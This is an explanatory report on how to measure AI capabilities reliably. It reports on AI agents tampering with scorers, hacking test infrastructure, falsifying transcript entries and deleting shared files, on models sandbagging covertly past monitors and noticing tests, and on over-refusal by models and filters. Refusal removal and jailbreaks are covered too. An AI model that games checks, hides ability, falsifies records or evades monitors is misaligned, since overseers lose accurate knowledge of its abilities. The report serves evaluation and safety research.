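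The 50% figure is weak evidence about current models. The study used two small, old ones, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen1.5 7B, and counted any change to the scoring script as an attempt to tamper. It also used two agent designs in equal numbers, and the rate was exactly half for both models, so one design may have edited the script every time and the other never. The result for locking is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on why the agent made the edit.

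Locking the scorer doesn't protect the held-out test data. The researchers also wrote a scripted attacker that tampered with the scorer and read the held-out data. It still read the data in every run when they locked only the scorer, and it still changed the score when they blocked only access to the data. It failed completely only when they did both.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) combines these protections in a set of AI research tasks. Pilot runs had exposed shortcuts, so the designers kept the test data away from the agent being tested and had a separate agent calculate the score with a standard program. Another agent reads each transcript for signs of cheating.

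### Adding hidden checks

A model can write code that handles only the test cases it can see. Hidden tests with different values catch this, and CAISI suggests them for coding tasks. They matter most when passing the visible tests appears to be the whole goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

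A hidden check can reject a correct solution if it requires something the task never mentioned, as with the unstated parameter in SWE-bench Verified. In a dangerous-capability test, that error makes the model look safer than it is. Designers can reduce the risk by having several people solve the task in different ways and confirming that every valid solution passes.

Another option is to leave a loophole open on purpose and monitor it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This gives a reliable count without a human or AI judge having to interpret the transcript, but it misses any other shortcuts the model may find.

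### Impossible tasks and the Hugging Face incident

Some tasks have no legitimate solution, so they lower the score of any model that attempts them honestly. Suppose that 35 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 39 of the other 65. It scores 39%, though it solved 60% of the solvable tasks. No model that followed the rules could reach a threshold of 70%. A model that cheats can pass the impossible tasks too, which inflates its score.

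OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026 with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag. In a serious failure of both security and measurement, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

Many of ExploitGym's tasks could not be solved as instructed, because they come from vulnerabilities in real software, and not all of these let an attacker run their own commands. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* estimates that only 60% to 70% of the tasks are possible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

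These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30% to 40% of the tasks (about 270 to 360) are impossible, OpenAI's models must have produced correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks. The estimate may be too pessimistic, or the models may have reached some flags by routes that the task ruled out. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags because it checked the flag and not the method, a gap CVE-Bench had also had.

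Much of what followed came from the unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within hours the agents had a general way to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer gave full credit for a correct flag, even on a task that nobody could solve.

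The agents didn't know this. They had read about ExploitGym's published scoring method, which also checks whether the model used the specified vulnerability, and assumed OpenAI had included that check. They kept looking for ways to satisfy or fool it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

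Some agents also falsified their records. METR evaluated transcripts from agents that had joined in the unauthorised communication and found small false entries in roughly 7% of those transcripts. That figure isn't a rate for evaluations in general. But evaluators who read transcripts to catch cheating need to record the agent's actions from outside any machine it controls, for the same reason that they need to keep the scorer outside.

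Communication between agents also makes the statistics less reliable. Fifty-nine failures in a row can rule out a 5% success rate only if the attempts are independent, which they aren't when agents share discoveries. Cheating can also spread between agents. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves.

Designers can find impossible tasks in advance by requiring a working solution for each one. It would be better to report unverified tasks separately than to delete every task that no model has solved, because some are merely hard, and a rule-out test needs hard tasks to detect a jump in ability. Evaluators could also let a model declare a task impossible and then check its reasons. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely. But a model that is allowed to stop may give up too soon, so evaluators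 should count how often it declares a solvable task impossible.

### Rules that the evaluator will enforce

Technical barriers can't fully determine what counts as a solution, so evaluators have to specify the rest in the instructions. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt restricted models to the information, files and machines provided. CAISI warned them that it would monitor them and that they would fail if they looked up public exploits or further details of the named vulnerability, but the prompt did not require them to use that vulnerability.

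The new prompt explicitly allows models to download and inspect the target's source code but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. A separate rule requires models to cause the effect through the named flaw. If they cause it another way, such as by overloading the server, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure.

CAISI advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. If a ban isn't enforced, a model that obeys it could score lower than an equally capable model that ignores it, and the comparison would then measure obedience as well as skill. An unnecessarily broad ban can make both models look weaker than they would be if an attacker used them.

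When violations are rare, evaluators can find them in the transcripts and discard those attempts. When they are common, CAISI suggests adding an AI judge to the scorer to fail any attempt that breaks a rule. The clearer prompts also made CAISI's transcript reviews more accurate, with fewer false alarms.

Warnings work better on recent models than they did on o3, but they can have side effects. In the Cybench experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the strictest wording greatly reduced cheating overall, yet four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A list of forbidden actions can't cover a flaw its author doesn't know about. Efroni designed the planted shortcuts partly to test whether a prompt deters cheats it doesn't mention.

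### Current cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The table also includes figures for Claude and Grok from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

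| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be.

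Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes fooling a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. That is bad conduct in an assistant, but it isn't a false pass on a hacking test. The cheating rates therefore can't be subtracted from a capability score, and a model near the bottom of the table might gain nothing by cheating on a well-protected test.

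A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence that a model will behave well in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where tasks are harder, some may be impossible, and evaluators often remove safeguards. METR found that o3's rate varied from 0.7% to about 30% depending on the tasks. All five frontier models that UK AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The set-up also matters. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

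## Separating refusal and weak elicitation from inability

A scorer usually records the same failure whether a model lacked the skill, declined to use it, or never had a working tool. To learn which failures are evidence of inability, evaluators have to check how each failed attempt ended, remove whatever got in the way, and run the task again.

### How each obstacle appears in a transcript

An open refusal is the easiest to find because the model writes that it can't help. The attempt then gets no credit, and in a long agent task, a refusal halfway through can waste all the earlier progress.

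A soft refusal looks more like giving up. The model starts the task, then stops using its tools and declares the task impossible, asks for information it could find itself, or tells the user what to do. A model that has run out of ideas may write much the same, so evaluators need to check what it left untried. If the model never opened a file that the task supplied, they shouldn't count the attempt as a full one.

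Some refusals come from a separate filter that many developers run, which can block a request before the model sees it or a reply before the user does. The transcript then contains a standard notice or an error code in place of the model's words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used these markers to distinguish the filter's refusals from the model's. The study gave 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, to 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and in most combinations the filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of attempts and the model declined 4%. The model might have declined more without the filter, since it had no chance to decline the blocked requests.

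Outside testers can't always tell why a model refused. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused exam questions on anatomy and pharmacology, and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. These topics are far from those Anthropic says its biology filter targets, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that filter or another safeguard was responsible.

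When tools are broken, the transcript shows error messages, repeated commands, or tools that the model never manages to use. The transcript stops mid-task when the budget runs out, and it can also stop because the model has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

### UK AISI's review of hacking attempts

UK AISI looked for these problems in 6,390 transcripts and published the results in October 2025 as *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. The transcripts recorded nine models, from two developers labelled A and B, attempting each of 71 private capture-the-flag challenges ten times. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Staff read a sample of failed attempts by hand, searched the transcripts for key phrases, and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages.

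| Sign of trouble | Model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Text refusing to help | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| Text refusing to help | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| Usage-policy flag | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Calling the task unsolvable, asking for more information or instructing the user | B1, B2, B3 | 20% to 60% of messages on ten unsolved tasks |
| No tool call | B1, B2, B3 | More than 25% of messages |

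B4 was the worst case. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. The model usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The software treated this as a wrong flag and prompted the model to continue, and the model refused again.

How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts worked. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If it makes ten real attempts, it has an 89% chance of at least one success. If it refuses three of the ten, the chance is still 79%, but if it refuses all ten, the chance is zero. UK AISI thought B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate without the refusals, but couldn't confirm this from its data.

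The review also shows why evaluators need more than one search method. The phrase search found a policy flag in nearly a third of B5's transcripts, but GPT-4.1 flagged almost nothing in B5's messages. GPT-4.1 had checked only 20 of the tasks, and more than three-quarters of B5's messages contained no commentary for it to read. Two of developer A's models hardly used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to high, and this fault left no sign of failure.

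### Testing a helpful-only model

The first remedy is to test a helpful-only version of the model with the developer's filters switched off. Removing only the refusal training would not have prevented most of GPT-5.5's refusals on the biology tasks.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested open models with and without their safeguards. Each model's score was the share of dangerous requests it complied with, multiplied by its accuracy on questions in the same field. In biology, most of the original models scored below 0.05. Removing the safeguards made them comply far more often but left their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same, so the safeguards had mostly hidden the models' knowledge without reducing it.

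When the researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, the models' written answers usually got worse. Refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing, left the quality of the answers about the same. This difference didn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. A helpful-only model may therefore be weaker than the model it stands in for, and a multiple-choice test may not detect this.

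Suppose a model with its safeguards on solves 6 of 50 hacking tasks, and its helpful-only version solves the same 6 plus 9 more. The transcripts show that the safeguarded model refused 7 of those 9 tasks and tried but failed the other 2.

The score rises from 12% to 30%, but open refusals can account for at most 14 of those 18 points. Even on the 7 refused tasks, the evaluators have seen only the helpful-only version succeed. The safeguarded model most likely failed those tasks because it refused, but the training that removed the refusals may also have changed the model's ability. If that training included worked examples of hacking, for instance, the helpful-only version may have learned new skills from them.

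The other 2 tasks are harder to explain. The helpful-only version may have been lucky, the safeguarded model may not have made a full effort, or the extra training may have changed what the model can do. Luck is quite plausible, because if two equally able versions attempted both tasks and got different results on each, the helpful-only version would do better on both one time in four.

The evaluators could repeat those tasks several times with each version, which would help to rule out luck. They could also give both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, which neither should refuse. A clear gap in performance on the harmless tasks would suggest that removing the refusals had changed more than the model's willingness to help.

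Neither version solved 35 of the tasks, but that doesn't prove the model can't solve them. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused occasionally, and a helpful-only model can also run out of budget, struggle with its tools or deliberately underperform.

### Improving prompts and tools

In 2024, METR tested early versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on autonomy and AI research tasks. The models did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Many of the failures looked fixable, and small changes to the agent software had already improved performance substantially. METR ran out of time with the models before it could resolve the remaining problems.

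METR drew a firmer conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then read many failed attempts and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed attempts. But GPT-5's estimate rose by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change. Both estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were well within the original 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

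The agent software seems to have mattered more. When METR used OpenAI's own Codex software instead of its usual set-up, the estimated horizon fell below an hour, although METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a developer's own agent software gets the best performance from its model, and they may depend on the developer to tell them what does. OpenAI stated that it had shared any technique it knew to improve performance drastically, and METR took this on trust.

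### Allowing more tokens and attempts

A willing model with good tools can still run out of tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests with the security company Irregular at much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens rarely helped them. Models released since November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

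Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 8 million tokens would report about 16%. If the level of concern were 20%, the model would appear to be below it, even though it would reach 20% at around 14 million tokens.

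The cost isn't prohibitive. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,550. Irregular proposes finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. That helps avoid waste, but a well-funded attacker might spend more, so a test meant to rule out a capability may need a larger budget.

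Small token budgets understate performance most on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), UK AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. UK AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the leading models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% time horizon. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI used the smaller budget in its transcript review, though the older models in that review would probably have gained less from a larger one. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a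 fixed small budget can hide progress between generations.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with inference budgets well above the usual ones and compared the gains across subjects. For benchmarks with a range of usual budgets, the table gives the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
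|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

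The coding benchmarks already had large budgets, which helps explain their small gains. METR likewise saw only modest improvement beyond 5 million tokens when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a much larger one made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

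McFadyen and colleagues also looked at UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even with that budget, their scores are therefore only a lower bound on what the models could do.

Letting a model submit more than one answer also raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and gave credit if any was correct. The gain over the first submission alone ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it.

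This kind of feedback is realistic in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. Someone who follows a model's advice on growing a pathogen can't tell right away whether it worked. If evaluators gave a model hundreds of tries at a biology question and told it when it was right, the score would overstate how much the model could help that person.

### Fine-tuning

Some abilities may not appear until evaluators fine-tune the model on similar tasks, so the inability argument in *Safety Cases* counts a failure only if it persists after such training. But fine-tuning can also teach the model something it didn't know.

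The Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi models show how much additional training can raise a score. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. One version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on the same test.

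That 57-point improvement probably wasn't all hidden ability in K3. Moonshot trained the new model across hundreds of subjects, far beyond what most criminals could afford. But K3's weights were public, so a state or a rival company could also have trained it further. Evaluators of an open model need to decide whose resources they are trying to match, then choose how much to fine-tune it on that basis.

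### Withheld ability and removed ability

The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released scored 81%, while a version trained with cyber-related data scored 90.5%. For the released version, Moonshot had removed that data from its training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

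Refusal training stops a model from using an ability it still has, so a helpful-only version or a successful jailbreak can reveal it. Cutting the training data is supposed to keep the model from learning the ability. If Moonshot's cuts worked as intended, a helpful-only version of the released model would still score about 81%.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The other 48 points of improvement came without the removed material, probably in large part from better general coding. Moonshot built the new model on K3, so cutting material from the later training wouldn't have erased what K3 had already learned.

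These scores can't show that the whole 9.5-point drop is lost ability, because the released version may also have refused more often. Comparing helpful-only versions of both models would settle this. Evaluators could then fine-tune the released model on hacking tasks and measure how much training it needs to catch up. In October 2026, UK AISI found data filtering in open protein models effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

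### Whether helpful-only results overstate the risk

Under its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed almost no requests for a proof-of-concept exploit. Customers never get the helpful-only model, so testing it greatly exaggerates what an ordinary user could do with the product as sold. But a developer can't use the safeguarded score to decide whether the safeguards are necessary. If it mistook the low score for inability and relaxed the safeguards, users would gain access to the ability they had been blocking.

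The safeguards may also fail. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters and remove its refusals, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* did with open models. The helpful-only score is the relevant one for this threat, but how much it should count depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, don't require theft. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Still, a jailbreak that works on one question may fail during a long agent task, where a single refusal can end the attempt, and the developer may ban the account. The helpful-only score is a better guide to the most a jailbreaker could achieve than to what a typical one would. To estimate the risk from a closed product, evaluators need that score and a separate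 test of how well the safeguards withstand determined attackers.

The objection is weakest for open models, because a test with their refusals intact would measure a safeguard that anyone who downloads the weights can remove. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that open models had almost no guardrails after their refusals were removed. The Decoder reports that UK AISI warns of a "persistent and irreversible" danger of misuse as open models get better at hacking.

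## Testing for deliberate underperformance

A helpful-only model with good tools and a large budget can still score below its ability if it deliberately holds back, which is called sandbagging. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the likely motive would be to avoid restrictions on the model's release. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging on these evaluations from sandbagging on safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws. Safety work is harder to check because there is often no correct answer to compare it with.

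Researchers have studied sandbagging by telling models to underperform, training them to, or describing consequences that give them a reason to. They have also searched real evaluations for models that sandbag unprompted. Nearly all the positive results come from models that researchers had instructed, trained or given a motive. UK AISI searched 2,700 records from real evaluations and confirmed no cases.

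### Models told to underperform

In 2024, Van der Weij and colleagues showed that both prompting and fine-tuning can make a model do badly on dangerous-capability tests while it keeps its general performance (summarised in Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*).

Experiments that instruct a model to underperform measure whether it can do so convincingly, not whether it would choose to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) asked models to hit chosen accuracy levels on a general-knowledge test. The models best at following instructions were also the most prone to sandbagging, which is unsurprising because the instructions were to sandbag.

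Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can be hard to detect. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read the models' reasoning on the questions they had got wrong only when told to sandbag. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of these cases for Sol but less than 11% for Astra. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

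OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring system, which has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. On WMDP, this monitor caught almost no sandbagging from either model, even when OpenAI hadn't asked them to hide it. The monitor wasn't built to detect sandbagging specifically, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks much like ignorance. OpenAI concluded that the monitor probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

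A very low score can reveal deliberate underperformance without any access to the model's reasoning. To score far below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, a model has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. Guessing on 100 questions produces 15 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed this idea from clinical tests for patients who feign impairment, but found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks B scores 25%, so its score can't be distinguished from guessing.

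Whether a sandbagging model scores below chance seems to depend partly on the prompt. Bloom and Cooney report in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that two Llama models scored well below chance on multiple-choice tests when told to imitate a very weak model. But a competent sandbagger doesn't need to score that low, and Astra's score of 68.9% was far from chance.

### Models given a reason to underperform

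*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2024 that some leading models strategically underperformed in scenarios designed to give them a motive. In a typical scenario of this kind, the model learns that a high score will lead its developer to remove the ability being tested or shut the model down.

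Apollo's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reproduce this. OpenAI's system card reports that Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads a test can't sandbag on it very effectively, but its good behaviour is also weak evidence of what it would do if it understood the test.

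Prompt wording can change how much a model underperforms. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when given prompts designed to heighten their awareness of being tested. Coding was an exception, as models wrote in their reasoning that they would deliberately underperform but then produced correct code. Similarly, OpenAI found that Sol didn't underperform on coding tasks even when told to. Astra did, so evaluators can't count on coding tests to resist deliberate underperformance.

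*Propensities Please* (2026) isolates the effect of a test's consequences more cleanly. It gives the model the same harmless questions with and without a note saying they are part of a fictional dangerous-capability test, so a lower score with the note can't be due to harder questions. However, the model's instructions both say that a high score would lead to its modification and tell it to underperform covertly, so a drop would not show that the motive to avoid modification was enough by itself.

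### The search for unprompted cases

UK AISI looked for sandbagging in its own records from January to March 2025. It had Claude Sonnet 4 score 2,700 transcripts of agents attempting cyber and autonomy tasks for signs of deliberate underperformance, awareness of being tested, and refusal. The model scored each transcript three times, and the researchers used the median.

| Behaviour | Transcripts flagged | Confirmed by human review |
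|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 12 | 0 |
| Awareness of being tested | 17 | 2 |
| Refusal | 16 | 3 |

There were no confirmed cases of sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts. If the monitor caught every case, a standard calculation would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. On about 100 transcripts that the researchers had made for testing, the monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging, which raises the limit to 0.13%. But the researchers had told the models in those transcripts to leave notes about their strategy, so real cases may be harder to catch. If the monitor caught only 11% of real cases, the limit would be about 1%.

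This calculation treats the transcripts as independent, although a single sandbagging model could account for many cases. Bloom and Cooney also accept that models may have sandbagged without mentioning it in their reasoning, but they consider this unlikely because the models of early 2025 were so unreliable. That argument is weaker for Astra, which can do much more without writing out its reasoning.

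Anthropic has made a similar check. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of its method, describes a review of 1,000 Claude Mythos Preview transcripts, including 597 in which a helpful-only version attempted biology tasks. Another Claude model graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy. In the model's system card, Anthropic still lists possible sandbagging among the limits on its confidence in tests of the model's ability to act covertly, because it hadn't fine-tuned the model on those tasks.

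Some of the closest evidence of unprompted sandbagging comes from simulated research rather than capability tests. Apollo gave models a research task about the welfare of AI models and checked whether they falsified the data labels. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which it was told how inaccurate data would harm welfare. In separate simulations, UK AISI found no confirmed case of either model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Models therefore sometimes do deliberately bad work without being told to, but this is quite different from hiding a dangerous skill.

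### Awareness of being tested

A model that sandbags only on evaluations has to recognise them. Apollo counts how often models mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at its second-highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. For this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

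These rates depend heavily on the test. In Apollo's earlier comparison, a GPT-5.5 checkpoint mentioned being tested in 43% of samples and Sol in 16%. GPT-5.5's rate differs considerably between the two tests, so the gap between Sol's 16% and Astra's 41.1%, which also come from different tests, doesn't show that awareness more than doubled. A lower rate may also mean only that the model mentions its awareness less often. Similarly, METR (2026) wrote in its report on Sol that it might become more concerned if future models show far fewer visible problems, because they may have learned to evade detection.

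An agent's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score. In one of the two cases UK AISI confirmed, an agent was trying to rent a server in a simulated cloud service and kept getting connection errors. It came across the files that ran the simulation, realised it was in a test, and began searching them for the answer. The attempt to cheat failed, but it would have inflated the agent's score if it had succeeded.

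### The auditing game

Because confirmed real cases are scarce, researchers test their detection methods on models they have trained to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by researchers at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes one such test, run as a contest. A red team built both sandbagging and honest models, and a blue team had to tell them apart without knowing how they had been made.

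The final game used five models, two sandbagging and three honest. An earlier trial game used five different models with the same split. The trial was fairly easy for the blue team, which caught one sandbagger by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest models.

For the final game, the red team built both sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, which showed that the ability was still there.

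One sandbagger, Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of task. The red team trained it to match the weaker model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the words that model produced. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar counted the lines of its own list, including one for some chairs it had just ruled out, and answered 8. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its password was the indentation of its tool descriptions. It performed fully when they were indented by two spaces and badly when they were indented by the usual four.

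The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, so that strangeness alone wouldn't identify a sandbagger. Oak and an honest model called Baobab overused double negatives. Maple, also honest, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger.

The blue team had the models' weights and could change any input. It also had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison, but couldn't compare the five models with each other or try to work out which models they came from. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's final estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging in each phase.

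| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model honest. Its confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90% to catch a sandbagger. Still, after the first phase it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

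### Why transcripts, prompts and score comparisons failed

Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious because it made the kind of mistakes that a real, weaker model makes. Honest models such as Baobab and Yew did raise suspicion. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts suggested that the model's score of almost exactly 50% might be deliberate. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which looked suspicious because the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size.

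The team then tried prompts that included worked examples, encouragement and Bible verses, looking for one that would produce a surprising jump in performance. Honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. The team suspected Oak of underperforming on the hacking tasks after an 8-point rise, but had no principled way to distinguish that rise from the harmless ones. Asking the models to incriminate themselves didn't work either.

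Another common check is to compare scores across tasks and model versions. A model may be holding back if it codes well but fails simple hacking tasks, or if it does much worse than its predecessor. Cedar avoided this kind of mismatch by underperforming broadly. Models that aren't holding back can also have uneven scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, better than some much larger models. A developer that removes hacking material from training, as Moonshot did, should expect a real gap between its model's coding and hacking abilities.

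A finer test compares easy and hard questions within one subject, since a weak model should still get the easy ones right. Soopal and colleagues tried this on a small model they had trained to fail maths problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. The model failed at every level of difficulty, yet their check gave it a suspicion score of zero. They also found that a detector that catches one sandbagging model may miss another whose trainers have adapted to that detector.

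Repeated attempts are a simpler safeguard, because if one success is enough to pass, a sandbagging model has to fail every time. If a model could always solve a task but held back at random in 95% of attempts, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help against a model like Cedar, whose underperformance was built in and consistent.

### Probes and added noise

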